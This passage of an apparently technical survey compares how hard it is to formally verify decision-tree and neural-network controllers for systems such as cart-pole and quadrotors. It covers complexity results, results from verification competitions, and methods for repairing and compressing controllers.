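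The encoding also needs counters that can grow without limit, whereas a physical state usually stays within some range. If the range is bounded and the plant only adds fixed rational numbers, a run can visit only finitely many states, and a program can check them all. For more general plants, a bounded range isn't enough. In *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) recall an earlier proof that reachability with no time limit is undecidable for piecewise linear maps of a square with sides of length 1. In that setting, the state's digits serve as memory, and their number is unlimited. They show that the question becomes PSPACE-complete if each step instead rounds the state down to a fixed number of digits.

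### Realistic time limits

The PSPACE result has little bearing on a 200-step cart-pole check, because it depends on time limits that are exponential in the size of the tree. If the effort may instead grow polynomially with k itself, finding a failing run is in NP for the simple plant. The sequence of k leaves that a failing run visits is a short description of the run, and a linear program can check whether some start state follows that sequence and fails.

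Checking whether a closed loop can reach an error within a given number of steps is also NP-complete, even with a single tree. The proof can adapt the ensemble reduction so that one tree checks the clauses one after another. The state contains the true-or-false variables, which never change, and a clause counter that starts at 1. At each step, the tree uses the counter to select a clause and tests its three variables. If the clause is true, the action raises the counter by 1. Otherwise the action is zero and the state never changes again. With 13 clauses, for example, the counter reaches 14 after 13 steps exactly when the start state makes all the clauses true. If a counter value of 14 counts as an error, searching for a failing run solves 3-SAT. The problem is therefore hard whether it involves many trees used at once or one tree used repeatedly.

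The hardness here comes from the set of start states. From one known start state, a program only has to simulate k steps.

The problem can stay hard even with few state variables if the plant can also stretch and shift the state. Bazille and colleagues prove that the bounded question is NP-complete for continuous piecewise linear maps with only two variables. Their proof encodes the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. The digits of one variable store which numbers to take, with 4 for "take" and 1 for "leave". The other variable stores the place in the list and the sum so far. Each step removes one digit and, if it is a 4, adds the corresponding number to the sum. They write the digits in base 5 to leave gaps between valid codes, because the start region also contains many points that aren't valid codes.

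For ReLU networks with the simple plant, k copies of the network chained together form one long network, so the bounded question is again NP-complete if the effort may grow with k. The table marks the case with k in binary as "open". A network can recognise whole numbers exactly, so it can probably imitate the tree that runs the automaton, which would make the problem at least PSPACE-hard. But a network can also double a number at every step. After 10^15 steps, the state might need about 10^15 binary digits, so a simulation may no longer fit into polynomial memory. Bazille and colleagues also leave the binary case open for their maps.

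### What drives the cost in practice

All these results describe the worst case, and trained controllers rarely resemble 3-SAT problems. In set propagation, the method of Schilling and colleagues, a tree with three leaves could split a set into three pieces at every decision, giving 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, pieces after 100 control periods. But usually the whole set goes to one leaf, and the number of pieces doesn't change.

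A rough calculation shows how much depends on the exceptions. Suppose that at each decision a fraction p of the pieces straddle a split and divide in two. After 100 decisions, there are (1 + p)^100 pieces on average:

| Share of pieces divided at each decision | Pieces after 100 decisions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
| 5% | 130 |
| 20% | 83 million |
| 100% | 10^30 |

Real systems don't follow this formula exactly, but it fits Schilling and colleagues' experience that the amount of computation depends more on crossings than on the size of the tree.

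Their quadrotor tree, which steers a small aircraft with four rotors, has 177 nodes. Each of its 30 decisions ends at one of 89 leaves, so there are about 10^58 possible sequences of leaves. According to the paper's table, the proof took 84 seconds, less than the 101 seconds for the seven-node acrobot tree. The paper's text gives 6.5 minutes, which is still only about four times as long as the acrobot proof, for a tree with 25 times as many nodes.

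The plants probably explain much of this. In the quadrotor model, the acceleration depends only on the action, so the position during a control period is a quadratic function of time. The acrobot's motion is strongly nonlinear, and its proof can involve up to 500 decisions.

**State dimension** has little effect on checks of the tree alone, where the work grows in proportion to the number of variables. It matters far more for checks that work with sets of states. Cutting the start set into ten parts along each variable gives 10,000 boxes for the cart-pole's four variables and a million for the quadrotor's six. The polynomials in Taylor models also grow. One of degree four in time and four state variables has up to 126 terms, and with twelve state variables it has up to 2,380.

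**The horizon** is best counted in decisions, since each decision is another chance to cross a split. Half a second takes 25 decisions with a control period of 0.02 seconds and 250 with a period of 0.002 seconds. If the number of decisions, k, is written in binary, the number of pieces in the reachable set can grow doubly exponentially with the length of k. Schilling and colleagues conjecture that this growth is unavoidable for any method that computes the full set. The yes-or-no question needs far less memory, because a program can examine one run at a time without storing the earlier ones.

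**Nonlinearity** in the plant affects what can be decided as well as how much computation a check takes. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that safety is undecidable for nonlinear plants, even within a time limit and whatever the controller. The PSPACE result therefore doesn't cover the true cart-pole equations, and no sound method can settle every case with a nonlinear plant. Higher-degree polynomials or smaller start sets can reduce the number of false alarms, but both take more time.

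## Is a tree easier to verify than a neural network?

A rule about a single decision is easier to check on a tree than on a network, both in theory and in practice. For the closed loop, which is easier to verify depends on the plant, the verification tool and whether the network's actions are continuous or discrete. In most published comparisons the tree was easier to verify, but these comparisons are small, and the best-known ones use network verification tools that newer tools have since outperformed.

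### How tools verify a network

A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden ReLU units is enough to show the main techniques. Its output is

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5).

Suppose the output must never exceed 0.6. The rule holds, because the true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5.

A verifier can prove this by splitting cases on the units. Each unit is either off (its output is 0) or on, and once this is fixed for every unit, the network is linear:

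| Case | First unit | Second unit | Output | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 0.5 | on | off | x | 0.5 |
| x > 0.5 | on | on | 1 − x | below 0.5 |

Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues, works this way, but it splits on a unit only when it can't settle the question otherwise. The three cases are the leaves of a small tree that tests x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0.5, but the verifier has to work them out itself.

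The alternative is to pass bounds through the layers. With plain intervals, the first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output lies between −1 and 1. These bounds don't prove the rule, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x.

Linear bounds keep track of this dependence. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and max(0, x − 0.5) is never less than k(x − 0.5) for any slope k from 0 to 1. The output is therefore at most

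(x + 1)/2 − 2k(x − 0.5).

With k = 0, this can reach 1. With k = 1/4, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75, the best this method can do without a split. Splitting once, on the first unit alone, is then enough. If x ≤ 0, the output is 0. If x > 0, the first unit is exactly x, and choosing k = 1/2 gives a bound of 0.5.

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition for network verifiers, combines these techniques. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how it finds good slopes by gradient ascent, splits cases where the bounds are too loose, and feeds each split back into the bounds. It runs these calculations on graphics processors. For smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer program, as Kantchelian and colleagues did for tree ensembles.

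To verify the closed loop, a tool bounds the network's output over the current set of states at each decision, then computes the set of states the plant can reach next. The bounds can be tighter if the tool keeps the output as a function of the state. For example, the linear rule u = 1.32θ + 0.37ω brings the cart-pole's pole to rest. If θ and ω each lie between −0.05 and 0.05, the pole's angular acceleration under this rule stays within ±0.25. A tool that kept only the range of u would have to combine every value of u in that range with every state, and its bound would be ±1.12.

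### What the tools can handle in 2026

Two yearly competitions show the state of the art. VNN-COMP covers networks on their own, and a typical problem is to determine whether any small change to an image can change a classifier's answer. ARCH-COMP's category for neural controllers covers the closed loop.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later, eleven teams took part with 13 tools. Each correct answer earned 10 points and each wrong one lost 150, so guessing was a poor strategy. The benchmarks include small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the image classifier VGG-16 and a vision transformer, but a benchmark's inclusion doesn't mean that a tool can solve every case in it.

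Rounding is a greater problem for networks than for trees. A network adds up many rounded products, and two programs that add them in a different order can get slightly different outputs. In earlier VNN-COMP editions, a counterexample could break the stated limits by a small tolerance and still count, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

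An axis-aligned tree only compares inputs with thresholds, which involves no rounding. Rounding in the plant's equations affects both tree and neural-network controllers.

Closed-loop verification works with much smaller networks. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five tools on 12 benchmarks, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools on the same 12. No network has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. These are some of the 2026 results, all from the same hardware:

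| System | State variables | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller start set only |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | no proof | no proof | smaller start set only |
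| Cart-pole | 4 | not given | 227 s, smaller start set | no proof | no proof |

CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to the closed loop and uses Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it uses zonotopes for the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved. immrax models the network as adjusting its action continuously instead of holding it for a control period, so its results are for a slightly different system.

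The quadrotor has to climb to a given height and stay there. CORA handled the whole start set at once, with position and velocity each varying by ±0.4. CROWN-Reach had to split the set into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only when each variable's range was a hundredth as wide. One tool's running time is therefore weak evidence of how hard a controller is to verify.

Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the set of solved cases hardly changed. No tool has verified the docking problem from its full start set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

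They also suggest that the cart-pole is hard to verify because its controller acts so often. The network makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 over the ten seconds the property covers, and each can add some error. CORA's proof covers a set of starting states that is 40% of the required width in each variable, or about 2.6% of the required volume.

The five-node cart-pole tree, which Schilling and colleagues verified for all time in 15 seconds, was easier to verify than the network partly because its task was easier. From the eighth second on, the network must keep the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity within 0.001 of zero. By the benchmark's equations, a push at full strength changes the angular velocity by about 0.125 radians per second in one control period, so no tree that always pushes at full strength to one side or the other could satisfy this property.

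### Pong and the quadrotor

Bastani and colleagues made the first direct comparison, on pointwise robustness in Atari Pong. Their original network reads screen images, so they trained another network on the same seven numbers that the tree receives. They computed the robustness of the tree and the new network at five random states.

Reluplex can only check whether the action changes within a given distance, so Bastani and colleagues called it four times per state to find the distance to within 0.1. For the tree, they computed the distance to within 0.00001.

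| Controller | Time per state |
|---|---|
| Tree with 769 nodes | just under 2.9 s |
| Network, with Reluplex | 12, 136, 641 and 649 s, and one timeout after an hour |

These numbers have several weaknesses. They cover only five states, all from one game. The two controllers are different functions, neither copied from the other, and the paper doesn't give the network's size. Reluplex dates from 2017, before the tools that combine optimised linear bounds with case splits, and a newer tool might solve the same problems much faster.

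The time for the tree is out of date too. Bastani and colleagues solved a linear program for each leaf. With 385 leaves and seven variables, the interval formula needs only about 2,700 comparisons, which take a small fraction of a second. The time is also predictable because it depends only on the size of the tree, whereas the times for the network ranged from 12 seconds to more than an hour for the same network. The tree has this advantage whichever tool one uses to verify the network.

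The quadrotor comparison concerns the closed loop. Schilling and colleagues recorded 500 decisions of a network that steers a quadrotor along a corridor, and trained the 177-node tree to copy them. They verified the tree from the whole start set in 84 seconds or 6.5 minutes, the two times given in the previous section. For the network, they quote times published in 2019 by Ivanov and colleagues, who had to split the start set into 16 parts to limit the over-approximation. Each part took between 10 and 59 minutes.

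Run one after another, the 16 parts would take between 2.7 and 15.7 hours. On that basis, verifying the tree was between 25 and 670 times faster, depending on which figures one uses. But Schilling and colleagues didn't rerun the network's verification, so the tree and the network were verified with different tools on different machines. CORA, a current network tool, took 33 seconds on a quadrotor with twice as many state variables, although the plant and task were different. Rerunning the original problem with a current tool could change the ratio considerably.

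The comparison by Jain and colleagues is better controlled because they checked tree ensembles and their teacher networks on the same planning and robot problems. The trees did better in nearly all cases. However, all the controllers choose from a finite list of actions, so the comparison leaves out the situation in which a network has its greatest advantage.

### When a network is easier to follow

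Schilling and colleagues point out that a network with continuous output usually gives similar actions for similar states, while a tree can give completely different ones. They regard this as the main difference between the two verification problems, because a smooth controller allows a set of states to stay together rather than split up.

The cart-pole shows how large the effect can be. Take two motionless poles at angles of −0.015 and −0.013 radians, on either side of the tree's split at −0.014. After one control period of 0.02 seconds:

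| Controller | Angular velocity of the first pole | Angular velocity of the second pole | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-node tree | 0.160 | −0.164 | 0.324 |
| u = 1.32θ + 0.37ω | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

A reachability tool has to follow the two poles separately from then on if the controller is the tree. Under the linear rule, it can represent the whole set with a single slanted parallelogram for as long as the plant's linear approximation holds. A network trained to behave like this rule would have nearly the same advantage.

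A continuous controller can still be steep. If a network's output goes from full push left to full push right over a tiny change in angle, two neighbouring states can end up almost as far apart as they would under a tree. A tool can keep them in one set, but the set becomes long and thin, and enclosing it in a simpler shape may add many states that never occur.

The tree also has an advantage while a set of states stays inside one leaf, because the action is then an exact constant and the decision adds no error. With a network, the verification tool usually has to bound the output again at every decision, and some error remains even when all the states get nearly the same action. A tree can therefore be easier to verify than a smooth network if it rarely switches, but harder if it switches constantly.

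A neural network with discrete actions combines the disadvantages of trees and networks. It computes a score for each action and takes the highest, so its action jumps at a border, as a tree's does. These borders can be slanted and have many corners, and finding them requires reasoning about all the hidden units. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) reports that such networks tend to amplify the errors of reachability analysis.

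ARCH-COMP has one benchmark of this kind, a system that advises a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network scores nine possible new advisories. The tools solved each case in less than half a second, which seems to contradict the claim that such networks are difficult to verify.

However, each case starts from a very narrow set. The initial relative altitude varies by only four feet, the climb rate starts at a single value, and each run covers ten decisions. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that the whole set gets the same advisory, so it never has to split the set. These results don't show how well the tools would perform on a discrete network whose reachable set often crosses decision boundaries, as the cart-pole tree's does.

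### Converting a network into an equivalent tree

A ReLU network with discrete actions can be converted into a tree that makes exactly the same decisions. Chang and colleagues do this with a soft decision tree. At each split, the tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, converts it into a number between 0 and 1 with a smooth function, and compares the result with 0.5. This is the same as checking whether the sum is positive, so the converted tree is an ordinary tree with slanted splits.

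The algorithm starts with a single node that contains the whole input space. At each node it applies one of three rules:

1. If some hidden unit is on for part of the node's region and off for another part, split the region where the unit switches.
2. If every hidden unit is settled but different actions still win in different parts, split where the scores of two of these actions are equal.
3. If the same action wins everywhere in the region, make the node a leaf with that action.

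Each test is a linear program, because the network is linear in the input once the states of the earlier units are fixed. The algorithm splits only when both sides contain some input, so it creates no unreachable leaves.

In the paper's example, a network has one hidden unit, max(0, x), and three actions with the scores 0.001, 0 and max(0, x). The algorithm first splits at x = 0, where the hidden unit switches. If x ≤ 0, the first action scores highest. If x > 0, either the first or the third action can score highest, so the algorithm splits again at x = 0.001. The resulting tree has three leaves, two for the first action and one for the third. The second action never scores highest, so it doesn't appear in the tree.

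The conversion helps an SMT solver because the tree has no hidden units. The network's formula needs an extra unknown z for the unit, with the conditions z ≥ x, z ≥ 0 and "z = 0 or z = x". The tree's formula only relates x to the action. A bounded check of the network needs a new set of these unknowns at every time step. For a network with 16 hidden units checked over 25 steps, the conversion removes 400 unknowns, each with its own either-or condition.

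In return for this saving, the tree is larger than the network. Chang and colleagues prove that the number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, with an exponent that depends on the number of inputs and layers. For a cart-pole network with four inputs and two hidden layers, their bound grows with the eighth power of the width, so doubling the width could multiply the number of nodes by 256. For the networks they tested, including a mountain-car network with two hidden layers of 32 units, the conversion always took less than a minute.

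They then verified the networks and the converted trees with the same solver, which they had written themselves. When a single formula covered the whole run, the conversion didn't help enough:

| Check with one formula for all steps | Longest run solved within 60,000 s |
|---|---|
| Mountain-car, network with one hidden unit | 38 steps |
| Mountain-car, equivalent tree with three leaves | 64 steps |
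| Cart-pole, all networks and trees | 10 steps |

The time limit is almost 17 hours. Both mountain-car horizons are much shorter than the 132 steps the car needed in the proof by Schilling and colleagues.

Chang and colleagues did better with a recursive method. It moves one or two steps ahead, encloses the reachable states in a box and starts again from that box. This gives up completeness but keeps each formula short. With it they checked 200 steps for the mountain-car and 25 for the cart-pole. Verifying the trees was up to 21 times faster than verifying the networks on the mountain-car and up to twice as fast on the cart-pole. The speedup was larger when the network had more layers.

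These factors measure the benefit for one SMT-based method. Chang and colleagues didn't compare it with specialised network verifiers, which use bounds to avoid most case splits, but they list this as future work. The cart-pole property is also weak, because it only concerns the pole's angle at the end of the run. The paper's formula also reverses the goal, since it contains the states in which the pole leans by 12 degrees or more.

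An equivalent tree lacks some advantages of a distilled one. Its leaves have slanted sides, so the box formulas for robustness don't work on it, and neither does the reachability program of Schilling and colleagues, which handles only axis-aligned splits. It may also have far too many leaves for a person to read.

The advantage of exact conversion is that a proof about the tree is also a proof about the network. An engineer can verify the tree and leave the network in control, as Chang and colleagues propose. This would be a mistake with a distilled tree, which can be safe when its teacher network is not, as Jain and colleagues found with tree ensembles for robots. Even after exact conversion, the tree and the network are only equivalent in exact arithmetic. A deployed network rounds its scores, so it may choose a different action from the tree right next to a border.

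### What a tree costs in performance

The classic example of this tradeoff is half-cheetah, a standard benchmark in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network with a total reward of 4,189 into a tree that scored 4,014, a loss of about 4%. The tree has 9,757 nodes, more than twelve times as many as their Pong tree. This is a single tree from 2018, and Bastani and colleagues do not report verifying it.

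One drawback of a tree is its size. The robot needs continuous torques, and a tree with constant leaves has to approximate a smooth function by steps. In a problem with four state variables, halving the width of every leaf box in each dimension takes 16 times as many leaves. Putting a linear function at each leaf can reduce the number of leaves, but the verification method then has to account for how the action varies within a leaf.

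Distillation also causes a loss of its own, because it trains the tree to copy a network that may rely on distinctions a small tree can't make. SYMPOL (2025) avoids this loss by training the tree directly on the control task, and the SYMPOL trees that König and colleagues tested scored well on CartPole.

CartPole is too easy to show much loss in performance, though, since even a distilled tree with three nodes can get a perfect score on a version of it. The tree that Ren and colleagues trained to copy a predictive controller had a harder task and lost only 0.46%, but the plant was linear and each leaf held a linear function. None of these results shows that a tree small enough for today's closed-loop methods could match a network on a task like half-cheetah.

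Engineers who want to avoid this drawback can instead train a network that is easier to verify. The navigation benchmark at ARCH-COMP includes two networks of the same size for the same robot, which has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. One was trained in the standard way on individual states, and the other on whole sets of states, so that its training accounted for uncertainty about the state.

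| Tool | Standard training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |

For CORA, the change in training made verification about 180 times faster, comparable to the largest gains reported for replacing a network with a tree. Sasaki and colleagues don't report the two networks' rewards, so the effect of this approach on reward is also unknown.

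## What can be done with a tree that fails the check?

A tree that scores well in simulation can easily fail verification, as the six CartPole trees from the first section did. Three of the six came from a batch of 21 trees that König and colleagues distilled with VIPER, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128. None of the 21 passed, and the researchers found a real failing run for 20 of them. It is unknown whether the remaining tree, one of the three high scorers, is safe.

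An engineer can sometimes repair a small tree by hand, as with the extra question in the Pong tree or the new setpoints in the building controller. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues listed automatic repair as an open problem. Since then, researchers have tried retraining trees on their failures and changing individual decisions with the support of a proof. Another option is to discard the failed tree and compress a controller already known to be safe into a new one.

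### Retraining on the failures

VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, alternates between verification and training:

1. Follow the reachable sets through the tree and the plant until some set breaks the rule, and record the actions that led to each set.
2. Take the part of the set that breaks the rule and run the plant's equations backwards through the recorded actions. The result is a region of earlier states.
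3. Train the tree further with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Half of the practice runs begin in these regions, and the others begin in the normal start set so that the tree doesn't forget what it already does well.
4. Verify the new tree. Keep it if the proof reaches at least as many steps as before, otherwise discard it and train the old tree again with different random numbers.

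Step 2 is necessary because it is too late to act once the rule is broken. By CartPole's equations, a pole that crosses the angle limit of 0.21 radians at 1 radian per second will swing about 0.045 radians further even with the best possible push. The tree has to react several steps earlier, so VESPA goes back ten steps. For the mountain-car, it goes back all 200 steps to the start, because the first few decisions largely determine whether the car gains enough speed. Training then concentrates on the start positions that still lack a proof.

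König and colleagues compared VESPA with a version of the same loop that doesn't use counterexamples. This version starts all practice runs in the normal start set but still uses the verifier to decide which trees to keep.

| | Before | VESPA | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average number of steps proved | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: runs in which the verifier ran out of memory | | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
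| CartPole: average score (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain-car: runs that ended with a full proof | | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain-car: average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, the counterexamples mainly saved time. VESPA reached an average of 85.1 steps after two rounds of training, while the version without counterexamples needed ten rounds to get that far. By the end, it had achieved about three quarters of VESPA's gain, although both figures are lower bounds. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps. In most runs, the verifier ran out of memory while checking a tree that was already better than the previous one, so the verifier was the bottleneck rather than the training.

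The drop in score from 496 to 423 is serious. König and colleagues suspect it happened because the practice runs stopped at step 200, while the score counts up to 500 steps. A tree could learn to survive 200 steps in a way that leads to failure later, for example by letting the cart drift. The median score was still 492, so most trees lost little and a few lost a lot. The loop keeps or discards a tree based only on how far the proof reaches. Also requiring a minimum score would filter out the worst cases.

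The choice of trees also limits the result. König and colleagues used only CartPole trees for which the verifier found a violation before running out of memory. They left out 13 training runs where memory ran out first, so it is unclear how well the method works on the trees that are hardest to verify.

On the mountain-car task, most runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal from every start position. At the beginning, the proof covered only 56% of start positions on average. But VESPA's advantage over the version without counterexamples is uncertain. Both versions succeeded in 42 of the 60 paired runs, VESPA alone in 11 and the other version alone in 4. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. The 60 runs also come from only six different controllers, which further weakens the evidence.

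### Are the counterexamples real?

The verifier over-approximates, so VESPA may train on failures that can't happen. This is rare on the mountain-car. König and colleagues simulated 1,024 runs from each interval of start positions, and they found a real failure in all but 39 of the 2,737 intervals without a proof. Some of those 39 may contain failures that the simulation missed.

False alarms are much more common on CartPole, where splitting the start set removed most of the violations the researchers rechecked. They argue that false alarms don't harm the training, since the trees improved anyway. That is plausible, because practising from a state that never occurs does little harm beyond taking up time. However, for many of these trees, splitting the start set would have extended the proof without retraining, and the paper doesn't compare the two options.

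König and colleagues write that their CartPole proofs reach about nine times further than earlier work, which is true of the ten-step proofs by Bastani and colleagues and by Vasic and colleagues. But Schilling and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that their five-node tree keeps the pole within its bound forever. Both proofs cover all start states in which the four variables lie within ±0.05, so the start set doesn't explain the difference.

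The trees and the properties explain more. VESPA's trees have a depth of seven, so they can have up to 128 leaves. They must also keep the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, so the verifier has to follow the cart's position and velocity. The proof for the five-node tree covers only the pole's angle. VESPA has no fixpoint test. It drops a set if another set at the same step contains it, but it doesn't compare sets from different steps, so it can't prove that a property holds for all time.

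### Changing only the decisions that matter

Retraining can change any part of a controller, so removing one failure may create another, and repeated retraining and checking is not guaranteed to end with a proof. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes individual decisions and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged.

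Their controllers are Boolean circuits rather than trees, and they train them by gradient descent. Each circuit first compares its inputs with fixed thresholds, which divides the state space into boxes, and takes a single action in each box. The theory behind the repair depends only on this property, so it also applies to a tree with axis-aligned splits, whose leaves are also boxes with a single action each.

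A repair often has to come well before the failure. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. At each step it either keeps its speed or brakes, which lowers the speed by 1 until it reaches 0. It then moves forward by the new speed. A tree with one question makes it brake if the distance to the wall is at most 2. Starting at distance 6 with speed 3, the car crashes:

| Step | Distance | Speed | Tree's action |
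|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | keep speed |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | keep speed |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | (crash) |

Braking at step 1 only delays the crash, because the car would then be at distance 1 with speed 2 and would reach the wall even if it braked again. Braking at step 0 takes it to distance 4 with speed 2, and from there the original tree stops it at distance 1. It is therefore enough to change one decision, the one two steps before the crash.

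ReachECO finds such changes as follows:

1. Follow the reachable boxes forward until the controller's action in some box may lead to an error state, or to a state from which failure is known to be unavoidable.
2. Look for another action in that box that keeps the system safe up to the step of the failure.
3. If there is none, go back to the previous step and search again, looking one step further ahead.
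4. When every failure has at least one remedy, choose one action for each box so that all the remedies work together. Stay close to the original controller where possible.
5. Make the changes and resume step 1 from the earliest point they affect.

If preventing two failures requires different actions in the same box, the method goes further back to find remedies that don't conflict. It also records regions where no available action can prevent a failure, so it doesn't search them again. In the example, no available action can prevent a failure from distance 3 with speed 3.

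Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller the method returns as repaired is safe, either up to the chosen number of steps or for all time. They also prove that the method always stops if there are finitely many boxes and actions and the solver in step 4 finds a solution whenever one exists. It may stop with the answer "unknown".

A third theorem establishes completeness, meaning that an exhaustive search will find a safe controller if any controller with the same boxes and actions is safe according to the same over-approximation. Trying every action at every step is usually too slow, so in practice the search tries only a few, such as full braking, and can miss a repair that exists.

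| Task | Result | Boxes changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | all 5 controllers proved safe for all time | about 13% | 19 s on average |
| Spacecraft docking | all 3 proved safe until docked | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car steering around two obstacles | the one controller proved safe | 39 | 42 s |

Making the controller safe lowered performance on CartPole, but in the cruise-control task the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Kresse and colleagues also retrained the same controllers on counterexamples. This produced proofs too, but it changed the action in 97% of the boxes, and the researchers had to supply the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. ReachECO did not need this set, though it ran faster with it (2 seconds instead of 19).

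No tool in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition could verify the docking benchmark from its full start set. Kresse and colleagues covered a larger start set, but they used controllers they had trained themselves instead of the benchmark's network. The controller with 3,309 changes had failed in about a quarter of its simulated runs, but the changes affected less than 0.001% of its boxes.

The obstacle-avoiding car had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier reported a possible collision after three steps. The repair changed 39 boxes, some of which simulated runs almost never visit, so part of it may fix a false alarm. Changing a few decisions in states that rarely or never occur is still worthwhile if it makes a proof possible.

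Applying the method to a tree would first require cutting the region that needs a different action out of its leaf, which is often much larger. Each cut takes up to two new questions per variable. With four variables, 3,309 separate repairs could add about 26,000 questions, leaving the tree safe but too large for anyone to read.

### Compressing a controller that is already safe

Synthesis tools avoid the need for repair by computing the safe actions from the plant's equations. They divide the state space into cells and work out which cells can follow each cell under each action. They discard all cells that contain error states, then repeatedly discard any cell where every action might lead to a discarded cell, until there are none left to discard. A controller that starts in a remaining cell and always picks an action that leads only to remaining cells is safe forever.

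For the car approaching the wall, with speeds up to 3, the procedure gives this table:

| Speed | Crash unavoidable | Must brake | May brake or keep speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | distance 1 or more |
| 1 | never | distance 1 | distance 2 or more |
| 2 | distance 1 | distance 2 or 3 | distance 4 or more |
| 3 | distance 1 to 3 | distance 4 to 6 | distance 7 or more |

Real tables can have millions of rows, too many for the small computers that control most machines. *dtControl* compresses them into trees. Ordinary tree learning allows some errors on the training data because this may improve accuracy on new data. A single error in a controller could make it unsafe, so *dtControl* keeps splitting until the action in every leaf is allowed in all of that leaf's cells. As Schilling and colleagues point out, the table's guarantee then carries over to the tree. The guarantee applies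 only if the system starts in a cell the table covers. For example, the table doesn't cover a car at distance 1 with speed 3, because no action can keep it safe, but the tree still returns an action for it.

### Choosing among the safe actions

The size of the tree depends mainly on how much freedom the table leaves. In the example, braking is allowed in every state where a crash is avoidable, so a tree with a single leaf ("brake") is safe but useless, because the car just stops. A tree that keeps all the safe choices needs seven leaves with axis-aligned splits, but only two if it can split on a formula from physics, because the car may keep its speed v exactly when the distance is greater than v(v + 1)/2.

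*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes the same tradeoff in a cruise-control system. The synthesis tool Uppaal Stratego produced a 418 MB table with about 300,000 rows. A tree that keeps all the safe choices has 987 nodes, and one that picks a single action per state has three. The three-node tree can't hit the car in front, but all it does is slow down to the minimum speed. When the researchers added questions based on the equations of motion, they got an 11-node tree that keeps every safe choice.

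If one safe action per state is enough, the tool should choose actions that keep the tree small. *dtControl* chooses them while building the tree. At each node, it assigns each state whichever of its allowed actions is most common among the states at that node, then looks for the question that best separates the assigned actions. Ashok and colleagues improved on this by scoring each possible question on how many allowed actions the states within each side have in common. This can save questions when the most common action overall isn't the best choice on either side.

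These are the numbers of nodes for seven systems:

| System | States in the table | All safe actions kept | Random safe action | Best choice (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 271 | 253 | 531 | 7 |
| Heating in ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 42,155 | 7 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 6,347 | 454,587 | 123 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 987 | 382,737 | 3 |
| Voltage converter | 593,089 | 271 | 325,555 | 5 |
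| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,389 | not finished | 31,499 |
| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 12,573 | not finished | 97 |

Choosing a safe action at random destroys the regularity in the table, and some of the resulting trees have more nodes than the table has states. Compression also achieves little when the table allows only one action per state. The tree for one such aircraft controller, with 2.1 million states, had over 900,000 nodes.

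Dropping safe choices never makes a controller unsafe, but it can keep the controller from reaching its goal. If the table allows a robot either to wait or to move on, the tree may make it wait every time. Ashok and colleagues suggest avoiding this during synthesis by allowing only actions that make progress towards the goal.

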